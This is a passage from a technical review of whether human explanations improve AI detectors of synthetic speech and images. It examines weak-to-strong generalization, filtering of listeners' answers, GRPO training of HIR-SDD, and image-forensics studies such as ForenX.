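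A successful copy also does not show that the judge was skilled. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a university committee whose opinions of applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students. An equally weighted sum of the applicants' test scores, grades and a selectivity index correlated 0.48 with those ratings, although nobody's judgment had set the weights. Much of a copy's accuracy may likewise come from using sensible cues that all point in the right direction, whatever their exact weights.

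### Models that outperform their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a model that does better than every person it learned from. Their simplest case has a single expert who knows the best answer to every question but sometimes picks an answer at random. The best answer is still the most likely one for each question, so a copy sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the expert. If there are two possible answers, an expert who picks at random 92% of the time is right 54% of the time (8% plus half of 92%), and the copy is always right. The proof requires the expert's errors to be random. If the expert has a fixed false belief about some questions, the copy will give the same wrong answers.

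Researchers tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, played only between players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a chess program.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that low-temperature sampling acts as a vote among the players, since weak players often make reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

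The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players make more similar choices, and they found that the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions. In their interpretation, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Most of the mistakes that remain at 1500 are ones that many players would make, so voting cannot remove them. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers measured variety mainly in openings and endgames and did not vary it while holding skill constant. They also stress that their models removed errors and did not discover anything that a human expert could not have found.

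In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish this averaging of errors from two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each had some true and some false beliefs about this fictional world, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

When each expert's errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, however, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

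This result cannot carry over to telling real from fake. Wrong answers about someone's birthplace can be split among many places, so the right answer can win with 20% of the vote. When the only answers are "real" and "fake", every error is a vote for the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the votes. Spread-out errors also help explain the chess result, because most positions allow many different mistakes.

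Abreu and colleagues note that people often share misconceptions, so averaging their answers fails. A model can still do well if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. For example, most answers to a question about contract law would come from lawyers, and the model learns those answers. In simulations with enough experts who mostly wrote about their own subjects, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

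Detection datasets usually lack this advantage because their builders ask people to judge every clip or picture they are shown. Letting people skip items might restore some of it, but only if they can tell when they are guessing, and the overconfident judges of generated faces could not.

The third way is to combine knowledge from different experts. Some questions required two facts, and no single expert knew both. A model that answered these questions directly got up to 37% right, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts, and one that wrote out the intermediate fact first got more than 60%. Written reasoning increased accuracy more than any vote could have, because no expert had the right answer to vote for. A model might similarly combine one listener's remark about pauses with another's about pitch, although nobody in this experiment had to judge whether something was fake.

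### Errors that a model has trouble learning

So far, the copy has reproduced people's answers perfectly. Real models do not, and this can work in their favour. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the effect at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of an unreliable human. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. As a ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is

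share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, the student recovered roughly half the gap on 22 sets of language questions. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

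The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student copies none of its errors, they can agree on at most 70% of the items. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Longer training could reduce the student's accuracy. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. The researchers point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate. More data helps average out independent errors, but it also gives the student more opportunity to learn the shared ones.

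The student copied fewer errors when the loss included an extra term that encourages it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term works only if the student already has a good idea of the right answer.

Several later papers try to explain why students do not absorb everything. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), one early theory assumes that the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises a related line of work with the inequality

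student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the setting. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement. A large misfit implies improvement only if ε is small, because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new errors.

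Researchers disagree on what prevents students from fitting the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. It then studies simple models without these differences and finds that the number of examples the teacher labels also matters.

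*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most precise account of which supervisor errors a student copies, although it applies only to linear models, which are much simpler than language models. In the paper's main case, the student's error consists of the error it would make even with perfect labels and the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent their largest mistakes.

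The judges with shared errors from earlier in this section show the same thing. Their copy scored 40% because it could distinguish the items that 90% of people got right from those that only 30% got right. A model that could tell fake clips from genuine ones, but not misleading clips from easy ones, would avoid copying people's mistakes. It would learn to give the correct answer a 54% probability on every clip, so its most likely answer would always be correct.

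Burns and colleagues warn that models may find it harder to avoid imitating people than to avoid imitating the supervisors in their experiments, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well. The text used to train language models already contains much of what people believe about machines, including that computers sound flat and don't breathe. A listener who relies on such a belief makes errors that follow a simple rule, which a model can easily learn. The large student models in these experiments also knew much about the questions already from their training on general text. A model that has had little training on cloned voices has less knowledge of its own to use.

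Some developers now avoid direct imitation of weaker models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the view that such imitation lowers a strong student's performance and damages its general abilities. Its method compares a stronger model with a weaker one and trains the student on the difference between them. This method has no obvious equivalent for human judges unless the developer can identify which judges are better.

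Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Li and Cai prove that supervisors' disagreements reveal how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. If every supervisor's estimate is too high by the same amount, their predictions look exactly as they would if the truth were higher and the supervisors were right. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical supervisors and identical unlabeled data. In one, a model that learns from a supervisor outperforms it, and in the other, the model does worse. Only correct labels can tell the two situations apart, though a small number may be enough.

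When a voice detector is trained on listeners' judgments, 70% agreement that a clip is "genuine" could reflect good hearing or a shared mistake, and asking more listeners would not show which. Makers of speech datasets can check the judgments against their records of which clips are real, but people labeling lies may have nothing to check against.

### Keeping only the right answers

Where correct labels exist, developers can filter out people's wrong answers. The quality of the remaining reasons then depends on how many come from lucky guesses.

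Suppose that people either know the answer to a question with two options or guess blindly. If they know it a share k of the time, their accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2a − 1.

Half of all guesses are right, so for every wrong answer that the filter removes, one lucky guess stays in. Out of 100 answers:

| Accuracy | Answers kept | Based on knowledge | Lucky guesses | Share of kept answers based on knowledge |
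|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54 | 8 | 46 | 15% |
| 75% | 75 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 85% | 85 | 70 | 15 | 82% |

When judges are 54% accurate, keeping only their correct answers raises the share of informed reasons from 8% to just 15%. The other 85% come from lucky guesses. Choosing better judges helps much more. At 75% accuracy, the minimum that Dvirniak and colleagues set for their listeners, only a third of the remaining explanations would come from lucky guesses.

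People seldom guess at random, and following a misleading rule can do more damage than guessing. For example, a listener might answer "human" whenever a clip has audible breathing and "fake" whenever it doesn't. If breathing is audible in 60 of 100 genuine clips and 50 of 100 fakes, the listener correctly labels the 60 genuine clips with breathing and the 50 fakes without it, or 110 of 200 clips (55%).

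The listener writes "I can hear breathing, so this is human" for 110 clips and is right about 60 of them. The filter removes the other 50 traces. In the traces that remain after filtering, breathing always indicates a human voice, and silence between words always indicates a fake. A model trained on them would learn to treat a weak cue as perfectly reliable. Training on the correct labels of all 200 clips would avoid this, because the data would still include the 50 fakes with breathing. If the developer discards those clips along with the wrong answers, even a model trained only on the remaining labels will overrate breathing.

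Having several listeners per clip would keep more clips in the data, because someone else may have recognised the fake clips with breathing for another reason. But every surviving trace that mentions breathing as evidence of a human would still be about a genuine clip.

Without correct labels, a developer might filter by confidence instead. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the weak model was most confident about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Their weak models were usually more accurate when they were more confident, but a developer can't assume the same of people.

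STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method, applies the filter for correct answers to a language model's own reasoning. The model writes reasons and an answer for each question. The developer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the process. When the model fails, the developer can give it the correct answer and ask for reasons that lead there. The results are a machine equivalent of label-shown explanations.

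This kind of filter works better in arithmetic than in detection, because a guess at an arithmetic answer is less likely to be right. If a question has 100 equally plausible answers, someone who is right 54% of the time knows the answer in about 99% of the attempts that pass the filter. With two answers, the share is 15%, as in the table.

An advantage of STaR is that it can be repeated on new attempts. If informed reasoning always gives the right answer and uninformed reasoning does so half the time, each round doubles the odds that a surviving attempt is informed. Starting from 8%, the share rises to 15%, 26%, 41%, 58% and 74% over five rounds. This assumes the model can reproduce the informed reasoning on new questions, not just its wording. A developer who collects and filters human explanations only once stops at 15%.

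A better filter for human traces would test the reasons as well as the answers. The developer could count how often each reason accompanies right and wrong answers, separately for genuine and fake items. Warren and colleagues could make this kind of comparison with listeners' comments only because they had kept the wrong answers.

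## What happened when a model learned from listeners' explanations of synthetic speech?

Dvirniak and colleagues also collected wrong answers but deleted them before training. They used the correct ones to build HIR-SDD, a synthetic speech detector whose name refers to "human-inspired reasoning".

### Who wrote the explanations

The recordings are in English and Russian. Most come from public collections, including ASVspoof 5, and the researchers generated others. The listeners were native English or Russian speakers and earned about $8 to $10 an hour. They wrote a short explanation for each clip, and if they thought it was synthetic, they also ticked reasons from the list of 14.

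Most of the listed reasons describe mistakes in reading a text aloud, such as unnatural pauses, wrong stress, misread abbreviations and typing errors pronounced as written. Apart from "atypical voice characteristics" and "other", few could apply to a voice that reads well but sounds slightly wrong. Genuine clips have no list of reasons.

Warren and colleagues had tried not to influence their listeners. Dvirniak and colleagues gave theirs detailed instructions, practice examples and feedback on their accuracy as they worked, and retrained or removed those who did badly. They say they did not guide the listeners in writing explanations, but in the instructions they mentioned realistic pauses, natural intonation and breathing as signs of genuine speech. Some of the ideas in the explanations the model learned from may therefore have come from the researchers. Breathing is an especially doubtful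 sign, since it often misled Warren and colleagues' listeners.

After this filtering, the researchers checked 30 to 50 annotations from each remaining listener by hand. This left 124,410 annotations by 37 people, covering 32,045 synthetic clips and 9,369 genuine ones, or about three per clip. The comments average 12 words. The language model Qwen-32B translated them into English and rewrote them, together with the ticked reasons, as reasoning traces.

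If listeners either knew the answer or guessed, up to a third of these traces would come from lucky guesses. The filter also excluded fakes that fooled everyone who heard them, because those clips had no correct annotations, yet these are the fakes people most need a detector for.

### Training on traces, then on rewards

The researchers trained SALMONN-7B, an audio language model. Its two audio encoders turn sound into numbers, and its language model uses those numbers to write text. In trace training, SALMONN-7B learned to write its reasoning, then a list of reasons from the 14, and finally "real" or "fake".

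A model trained like this can write a fluent trace that has nothing to do with the recording. To discourage this, the researchers added a stage they call grounding. They altered recordings in known ways, such as by adding noise, blanking out short stretches or changing the volume, and encouraged the model to base its reasons on what it could hear. Since they had made the changes themselves, they knew the changes were really there, which they could not know about an odd voice that a listener described. But a model can learn to report inserted gaps accurately without learning which pauses indicate synthetic speech. Grounding made the traces more varied but did not significantly improve detection.

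The last stage was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1 with outcome rewards. The model wrote six traces for each clip. A trace earned rewards for a correct answer, for the right format, and for its score from another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which rated its coverage, relevance, logic and helpfulness. As before, a trace's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO normally also penalises the model for moving too far from where it was before this stage.

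To see the effect of the judge's score, suppose that a correct answer earns one point and the judge can add at most one more. These weights are hypothetical. The model produces six traces for a fake clip, all in the right format. Four give the correct answer and receive judge scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The other two give the answer "real" and receive 0.7 and 0.5. The correct traces then have advantages between 0.3 and 1.1, and the wrong ones have advantages of −1.2 and −1.6.

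If all six traces are instead correct and the judge's scores stay the same, the point for correctness no longer separates the traces. Dividing by the much smaller standard deviation then magnifies the differences in the judge's scores. The advantages now range from −1.5 to 1.5, so training discourages the lowest-scored trace almost as strongly as it discouraged a wrong answer before. On clips that the model already gets right, GRPO mainly trains it to write traces that the judge scores highly. The judge reads only text, so it can detect when a trace contradicts its own verdict, but it cannot check whether the speaker took a breath.

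### Detection did not clearly improve

The researchers tested their models on 20,000 clips from ASVspoof 5. In this table, "the annotated clips" are those that kept at least one annotation after filtering. F1 combines the share of genuine clips that a model labels "genuine" with the share of its "genuine" labels that are correct.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
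| Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a conventional detector | Labels of the annotated clips | 92.9% | 84.0% | 76.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | Labels of the annotated clips | 94.5% | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | Traces | 92.9% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
| SALMONN-7B | Labels of a second dataset, then traces | 92.7% | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| SALMONN-7B | Traces, then GRPO | 93.6% | 89.6% | 85.0% |

The fairest comparison is between label-only training and trace training of SALMONN-7B, because both used the same annotated clips. Trace training was worse on all three measures, including by 1.6 points on accuracy and 1.9 points on balanced accuracy. Training on labels before traces did not help.

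GRPO recovered most of this loss. The final model has slightly lower accuracy than the label-only model but slightly higher balanced accuracy. These two measures and the number of clips in each class imply that the label-only model recognised about 79% of the genuine clips and 98% or 99% of the synthetic ones. Trace training gave about 76% and 97%, and GRPO changed this to about 83% and 96%. (The F1 scores imply somewhat different percentages, but the same pattern.) GRPO therefore made the model more likely to answer "genuine", so it classified about 270 more genuine clips correctly but about 130 fewer synthetic ones. Changing the label-only model's threshold might have had a similar effect.

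GRPO also used additional data, listed in the results as "Val-1-GRPO". The paper does not define this set, but the similarly named Val-1-HL is the development part of ASVspoof 5. If the extra clips came from there, the model had more practice on the collection that also supplied the test, which may explain some or all of the gain. More data does not always help, however. When the researchers trained SALMONN-7B on the labels of both datasets together, its balanced accuracy was only 83.8%, lower than with either dataset alone. To find out what GRPO contributed, they would have to train the label-only model further on the same extra clips.

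The differences are also small, and Dvirniak and colleagues report that the models train unstably and overfit easily. They give one result for each method, so another run might change the ranking. These results suggest that a model can learn to write explanations without losing much accuracy, but they don't show that listeners' explanations improve detection.

### How closely the model's reasons match the listeners'

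Dvirniak and colleagues compared the reasons that the model listed with those that listeners had ticked, using the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of reasons on both lists / number of reasons on either list.

For the monotone narrator described at the beginning of this report, the model listed both of the listener's reasons and added "unnatural pauses". They shared two of the three reasons, so the overlap is 0.67. For another clip, the listener ticked insufficient variation in style and excessive speed, while the model listed lack of fluency, unnatural pauses and excessive speed. They shared one of the four different reasons, so the overlap is 0.25.

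The average overlap was 0.63 after trace training and 0.65 after GRPO, which the researchers regard as no real change. Two human annotators overlap by 0.78 on average, so the model came fairly close to human agreement.

But people agree much less about individual reasons. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across the individual reasons. Whole lists can overlap a lot because everyone ticks the same few popular reasons, and kappa corrects for that. When kappa is 0.05, knowing that one listener ticked a reason barely helps predict whether another will. A model trained on such ticks can learn how often people choose the reason, but not when it applies.

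Some of the model's traces contain details from the recording. The model described the monotone narrator's speech as unnaturally fast and pointed out an odd pronunciation of "Europe", which anyone could check by playing the clip. In a genuine recording with a television in the background, it identified the television.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, to score 1,000 traces for nearly the same qualities that GRPO had rewarded. The average score rose only from 5.1 to 5.7 out of 10, a difference they do not consider statistically significant.

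Scores based on text can be misleading. *SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked six audio language models, none of them trained for the task, to explain whether recordings were fake. Their explanations scored 83% to 85% for textual similarity to reference explanations. But when the models had to choose which of four acoustic features most strongly suggested a fake, they were right 12% to 24% of the time, no better than guessing. HIR-SDD had much more relevant training, but a high similarity score would not by itself show that it detects the acoustic features it describes.

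### New voices that sound genuine

HIR-SDD performs poorly on speech from modern, high-quality generators that were missing from its training data. Dvirniak and colleagues report that its reasoning often describes such fakes as genuine speech.

This looks like a human mistake. In the training data, listeners say a clip is genuine because the pace varies, the rhythm follows the meaning or the speaker breathes audibly. The filter removes the cases where listeners gave these reasons for accepting a fake, so the model could learn to rely on them too much. If it does, a new generator that imitates natural rhythm and breathing would fool the model for the same reasons it fools a listener.

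But detectors trained without human explanations also fail on unfamiliar generators. In *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on traces written by another language model. Each trace compared a recording with a genuine reference clip, using measurements of pitch, pauses and other features. The model reached 98.4% accuracy on fakes from ASVspoof 2019, an older collection, but only 50.0% on voices from two newer generators. A version trained without traces scored about the same on the newer voices, at 51.7%. When the researchers added some of the newer voices to the training data, a model trained on shortened traces reached 95.1%, so missing examples are enough to cause this kind of failure.

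The cause remains unknown, but two comparisons that Dvirniak and colleagues don't report would help to identify it. The first is to test the label-only version of SALMONN-7B on the same new voices. If it fails just as often, the human traces probably didn't cause the failures. The second is to ask listeners to judge those clips. If the trace-trained model mostly misjudges the clips that people misjudge, and the label-only model misjudges different ones, the trace-trained model probably learned the error from human explanations.

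### Other experiments with written reasons

Several other groups have tested whether explanations improve the detection of synthetic speech, usually with traces written by machines. Chen and colleagues report the largest gain, from 64.9% accuracy on the older fakes with label-only training to 98.4% with traces, even though they kept the language model frozen and trained only the part connecting it to the audio. But 64.9% is unusually low for label-only training. *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports 99.0% for a label-only model on ASVspoof 2019. The training and test clips differ between the two studies, but the gap suggests that traces mainly compensated for a setup that learned poorly from labels. When Chen and colleagues removed the acoustic measurements from the training text, a model trained on shortened traces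 gave every recording the same answer.

The frequency-time experiments had less room for improvement, since GRPO without traces already reached 96.3% accuracy on speech. A captioning model, given the correct label, described each recording's frequencies and timing, and another language model cleaned up the description. The resulting traces are the machine equivalent of label-shown explanations. Training on them before applying GRPO gave between 98.4% and 99.75% accuracy, depending on how the researchers used clips without a satisfactory trace.

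The traces seemed more useful for unfamiliar material. The researchers tested their speech-trained models on speech, singing, music and environmental sounds. Accuracy across the four averaged 82.5% with label-only training, 82.9% with GRPO alone, and 87.4% with the best combination of traces and GRPO. This somewhat supports the idea that explanations help a detector generalise, but the explanations came from machines that had been given the answers. The researchers report no result for traces without GRPO, so traces may work well only when combined with GRPO.

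Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *HoliAntiSpoof*, tested structured analysis instead of free-form reasons. Their model learned to report how a fake was made, which part of the recording was altered, and how the change affected the meaning. On familiar kinds of data, it was about as accurate as a model that gave only the answer (96.2% against 96.7%). It was less accurate on one unfamiliar collection (90.4% against 95.0%) and far more accurate on another (90.2% against 68.2%). The second collection consists mostly of genuine recordings in which a short passage has been replaced, so learning to find altered passages is directly useful there. The model learns this from records of the edits rather than from people's accounts of what sounds suspicious.

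People's judgments may be more useful when they are asked something they can answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechLLM-as-Judges*, collected human ratings of speech quality, including distortion, speed and emotional effect. They trained a model to predict these ratings as intermediate steps when assessing or comparing recordings, and to detect fakes as a separate task. The real and fake labels came from records of each clip's origin. They measured detection by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies equal shares of genuine and fake clips. Adding the intermediate ratings reduced it from 8.6% to 6.3%, and GRPO left it almost unchanged. The listeners' descriptions of how speech sounded improved detection, although the listeners did not have to judge whether it was real.

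### Reasons can make a detector easier to disturb

Dvirniak and colleagues cite *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026), an audit of how altering a recording affects a model's reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of five audio language models. One version gave only an answer, while the other first wrote reasons under six headings, such as speed, hesitations and signs of life. The headings came from Warren and colleagues' analysis of listeners' comments, and an AI model wrote the initial reasoning traces.

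The researchers then added background noise, changed the timing, or altered the volume and echo. The last two columns show how often these changes led each model to a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasons | Changes succeeded, answer only | Changes succeeded, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 92.1% | 97.0% | 25.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 98.0% | 98.2% | 36.6% | 45.7% |
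| Granite-3.3-8B | 99.9% | 96.1% | 34.4% | 49.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 97.8% | 96.4% | 40.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.9% | 95.6% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

On unaltered recordings, writing reasons made Audio-Flamingo-3 considerably more accurate, barely changed Qwen2-Audio-7B's accuracy, and made the other three models less accurate. On altered recordings, every model was easier to mislead when it wrote reasons. Noise may cause a model to make a mistaken observation and then base its verdict on it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because fine-tuning on reasons also changes the model in other ways.

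The researchers also replaced words in the script with synonyms and regenerated the speech. Here the versions with reasons were misled less often on average (61.7% against 71.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

On In the Wild, a collection of ordinary recordings from elsewhere, four of the five models were less accurate when trained with listeners' reasons, and the fifth stayed the same. Gemma-3n-E4B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 55.4%.

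The traces may be part of the problem. In one training example, a fake recording's perfect fluency is "a significant red flag", while in another, a genuine recording's fluency is "typical of a real person". Both examples also mention an absence of signs of life, which is treated as evidence of a fake in one and as normal for a calm speaker in the other. Training on such examples can teach a model to describe fluency in a way that suits its answer, but not to use fluency to tell whether a voice is human.

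Nguyen and colleagues also compared human and machine traces. They wrote 100 traces themselves, half for genuine clips and half for fakes, and used them to start a process in which a model repeatedly generates traces and trains on the results. They repeated the process with 100 AI-written traces, and with a mixture of both. The AI-written traces worked consistently better for both models tested. The researchers suggest that models adapt more easily to the regular structure of machine-written text. That may be right, but 100 traces by three researchers are weak evidence of what thousands of ordinary listeners could contribute. The AI traces also depended on human knowledge, because their headings came from listeners' comments.

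### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains a model on everything listeners wrote, including their explanations for wrong answers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many human errors HIR-SDD's filter kept out, or whether the remaining explanations caused any errors.

Indirect evidence suggests that wrong explanations would do harm. Wan and colleagues gave a model acoustic measurements to use when judging a recording, then swapped in measurements from a different recording. The model's equal error rate rose by 30 percentage points on one collection and 18 on another. But these measurements were part of the model's instructions. A model trained on wrong explanations might learn to ignore them, especially if they contradict each other.

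Dvirniak and colleagues are well placed to run the missing experiment because they collected listeners' wrong answers before filtering them out. They could train one copy of SALMONN-7B on all the traces and another on the same number of traces with correct verdicts. Training a third copy on all the traces, with the verdicts corrected but the reasons unchanged, would separate the effect of wrong answers from that of wrong reasons. The test should include fakes that fooled most listeners. If the first copy misses these more often than the second, it has learned people's mistakes. If the second also misses them more often than a model trained on the same clips with only labels, the filter did not remove all of those mistakes.

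## What does human guidance add to detecting fake images?

Several research groups have avoided wrong answers by telling people which images are fake and asking only what looks wrong with them. Others have let people guess, then asked them to mark suspicious areas instead of describing them in writing. Marked areas are easier to experiment with than text because researchers can test whether a model benefits from the areas people marked or would do just as well by focusing on any small area.

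### Explaining fakes that people know are fake

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ForenX*, trained a model that judges whether a picture is fake and lists its reasons. They began with LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures as input, and added a component that extracts signs of forgery and passes them to it. In the first stage of training, the model learned from the pictures' real-or-fake labels and from descriptions written by LLaVA itself. Even without human explanations, this stage produced a very accurate detector, which averaged 97.8% on pictures from eight generators after training on fakes from only one.

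In the second stage, the researchers used 2,215 realistic pictures from the image generator Midjourney, with explanations of why each looked artificial. They added 5,000 real pictures and 1,000 other fakes without human explanations. The annotators, who knew that all the Midjourney pictures were fake, drew boxes around areas that looked wrong and described the problem. GPT-4 Vision, a model from OpenAI, then turned the boxes and notes into a list of reasons.

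The researchers say they looked for pictures that were difficult for the best detectors but easy for people to recognise. The explanations therefore come from a part of the task where people do not perform near chance.

Much of what the annotators saw did not reach the model. In the paper's example, an image of a man in a suit holding a phone, they noted that his eyes did not match, his right hand had six fingers, and the phone was too long. GPT-4 Vision's summary kept only the point about the phone and left out the six fingers, which would have been the strongest evidence of the three. It added that the lapels might be uneven, patterns might be distorted, and shadows might not match the light, which could be said of almost any picture. The researchers explain that they had to omit some details to comply with OpenAI's restrictions.

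After the second stage, accuracy was 97.6%, slightly lower than before. Accuracy on Midjourney pictures, the kind that people had explained, did not change. A model that is already right 98% of the time has little room to improve, so this result is little evidence of whether human explanations could help a weaker detector. The researchers tested many parts of their system by removing or replacing them, but never repeated the second stage with the same pictures and no human explanations, so the extra pictures could have caused even the small drop.

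Another of their tests shows what the explanations might have contributed. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when the researchers asked the model whether the picture contained "synthesis artifacts" instead of whether AI had generated it, and to 50.7% when they told it to act as a forensic expert and check for artifacts. The model could identify fakes almost perfectly without connecting "fake" with "artifact". Human explanations could teach it that connection, but the scores in this test match those of the model before the second stage, and the paper gives no such results for the final model.

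Twenty people compared explanations for 100 fakes and preferred ForenX's to those from a version of LLaVA that the researchers had fine-tuned for detection. ChatGPT scored both models against reference explanations, and ForenX averaged 76.0 out of 100 and LLaVA 71.8. The largest difference was in similarity to the references (70.5 against 60.9), which is unsurprising because the researchers had produced the references in the same way as the training explanations. The fine-tuned LLaVA also lacked the forgery component, so the human explanations may not explain ForenX's higher ratings. Rating the first-stage model's explanations too would have helped to settle this.

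Some of ForenX's explanations are weaker than they sound. For a fake picture of a man with a pigeon on his shoulder, it gave as evidence that the bird defied gravity and had no visible grip, but pigeons do land on people. In another case, it called a picture fake because the car's steering wheel was on the right, when the wheel was actually on the left. It added, also wrongly, that cars in Japan have the wheel on the left.

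### What changes when people know the answer

Someone who doesn't know whether a portrait is fake has to weigh evidence on both sides. They might notice that the skin looks too smooth, but also that the hands are normal and the writing on a sign is legible, and conclude that the portrait is real. If a researcher tells the same person that the portrait is fake, they will probably mention the skin but not the hands or the sign. Their remark about the skin is just as accurate, but it doesn't show how they would have judged the portrait on their own, or whether they would have been right.

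Warren and colleagues' listeners explained away oddities they heard in synthetic voices. They would have had no reason to do this if they had known which voices were synthetic. Explanations written by people who have already seen the correct label therefore leave out the step at which many people go wrong.

If a developer tells people which images are fake before they describe them, none of the descriptions will come from lucky guesses. People can also describe the fakes that fool everyone, which would be lost if the developer kept only descriptions from people who answered correctly.

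However, people who must explain why a very good fake is fake may cite a feature that is nearly as common in genuine pictures. Suppose annotators mention smooth skin in 40 of 100 fake portraits, and 35 of 100 genuine portraits have skin just as smooth. Seeing smooth skin would raise the probability of a fake only from 50% to 53%. But the training text would mention smooth skin only as a sign of fakery, because nobody asked the annotators to look for suspicious features in genuine portraits. Adding labeled genuine pictures, as Tan and colleagues did, can correct the model's verdicts without correcting what it writes about skin.

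When annotators are shown the correct label before they explain it, their explanations are better treated as descriptions of possible flaws than as reasoning. A sixth finger is strong evidence of a fake whether or not the annotator knew the answer, but smooth skin, odd lighting or a stiff expression has to be compared with real photographs before it can count as evidence.

### Training a model to grade explanations

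In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave annotators even more information. Six trained annotators described 1,500 fake images, knowing whether each was completely generated or an edited photograph. For edited photographs, they also saw the instruction given to the editing program. They chose from 14 kinds of flaw, such as inconsistent shadows, illegible text or a wrong number of fingers, then drew boxes around them and added short notes. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, turned their annotations into full explanations. For real photographs, a GPT model wrote the explanations without human notes.

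The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. This is higher than the agreement on any of the reasons that Dvirniak and colleagues' listeners ticked. But the annotators already knew the verdict, so they did not have to agree on one. They also worked on separate images after ten shared practice images, so the figure may come from only those ten.

One of the paper's examples shows how much knowing the answer can influence an explanation. In an edited photograph, a man looks straight at the camera. The dataset's top-rated explanation is that he "maintains a direct and intense gaze rather than lowering his eyes", which does not fit a scene suggesting remorse. Few people would think of this unless they knew what the editor had changed. The lowest-rated explanation is that his gaze is perfectly normal and nothing indicates manipulation. That is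 wrong about the photograph's origin, but an honest viewer who had not seen the label may well write something similar.

The researchers used the annotations to train a model that grades explanations. To get enough examples, they had a language model write four worse versions of each good explanation, aiming for ratings from 1 to 4 out of 5. A second model rated each version, and if the rating differed from the intended one, the first model tried again with feedback. The researchers then had all five versions paraphrased so that the grader would not learn to recognise particular wording. From annotations on about a thousand images, they produced 20,625 training examples with ratings and 41,250 pairs of explanations to compare.

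The larger of the two graders has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of human experts, and it chose the explanation that experts preferred 98.9% of the time. But Qwen3-VL-235B, a general-purpose model about 30 times larger that did not have this training, chose the preferred explanation 99.4% of the time. The researchers also removed the cases on which their two experts disagreed, leaving the easier comparisons. And because language models wrote most of the bad explanations, the grader may have learned to recognise deliberately spoiled text better than the mistakes that people or detectors make.

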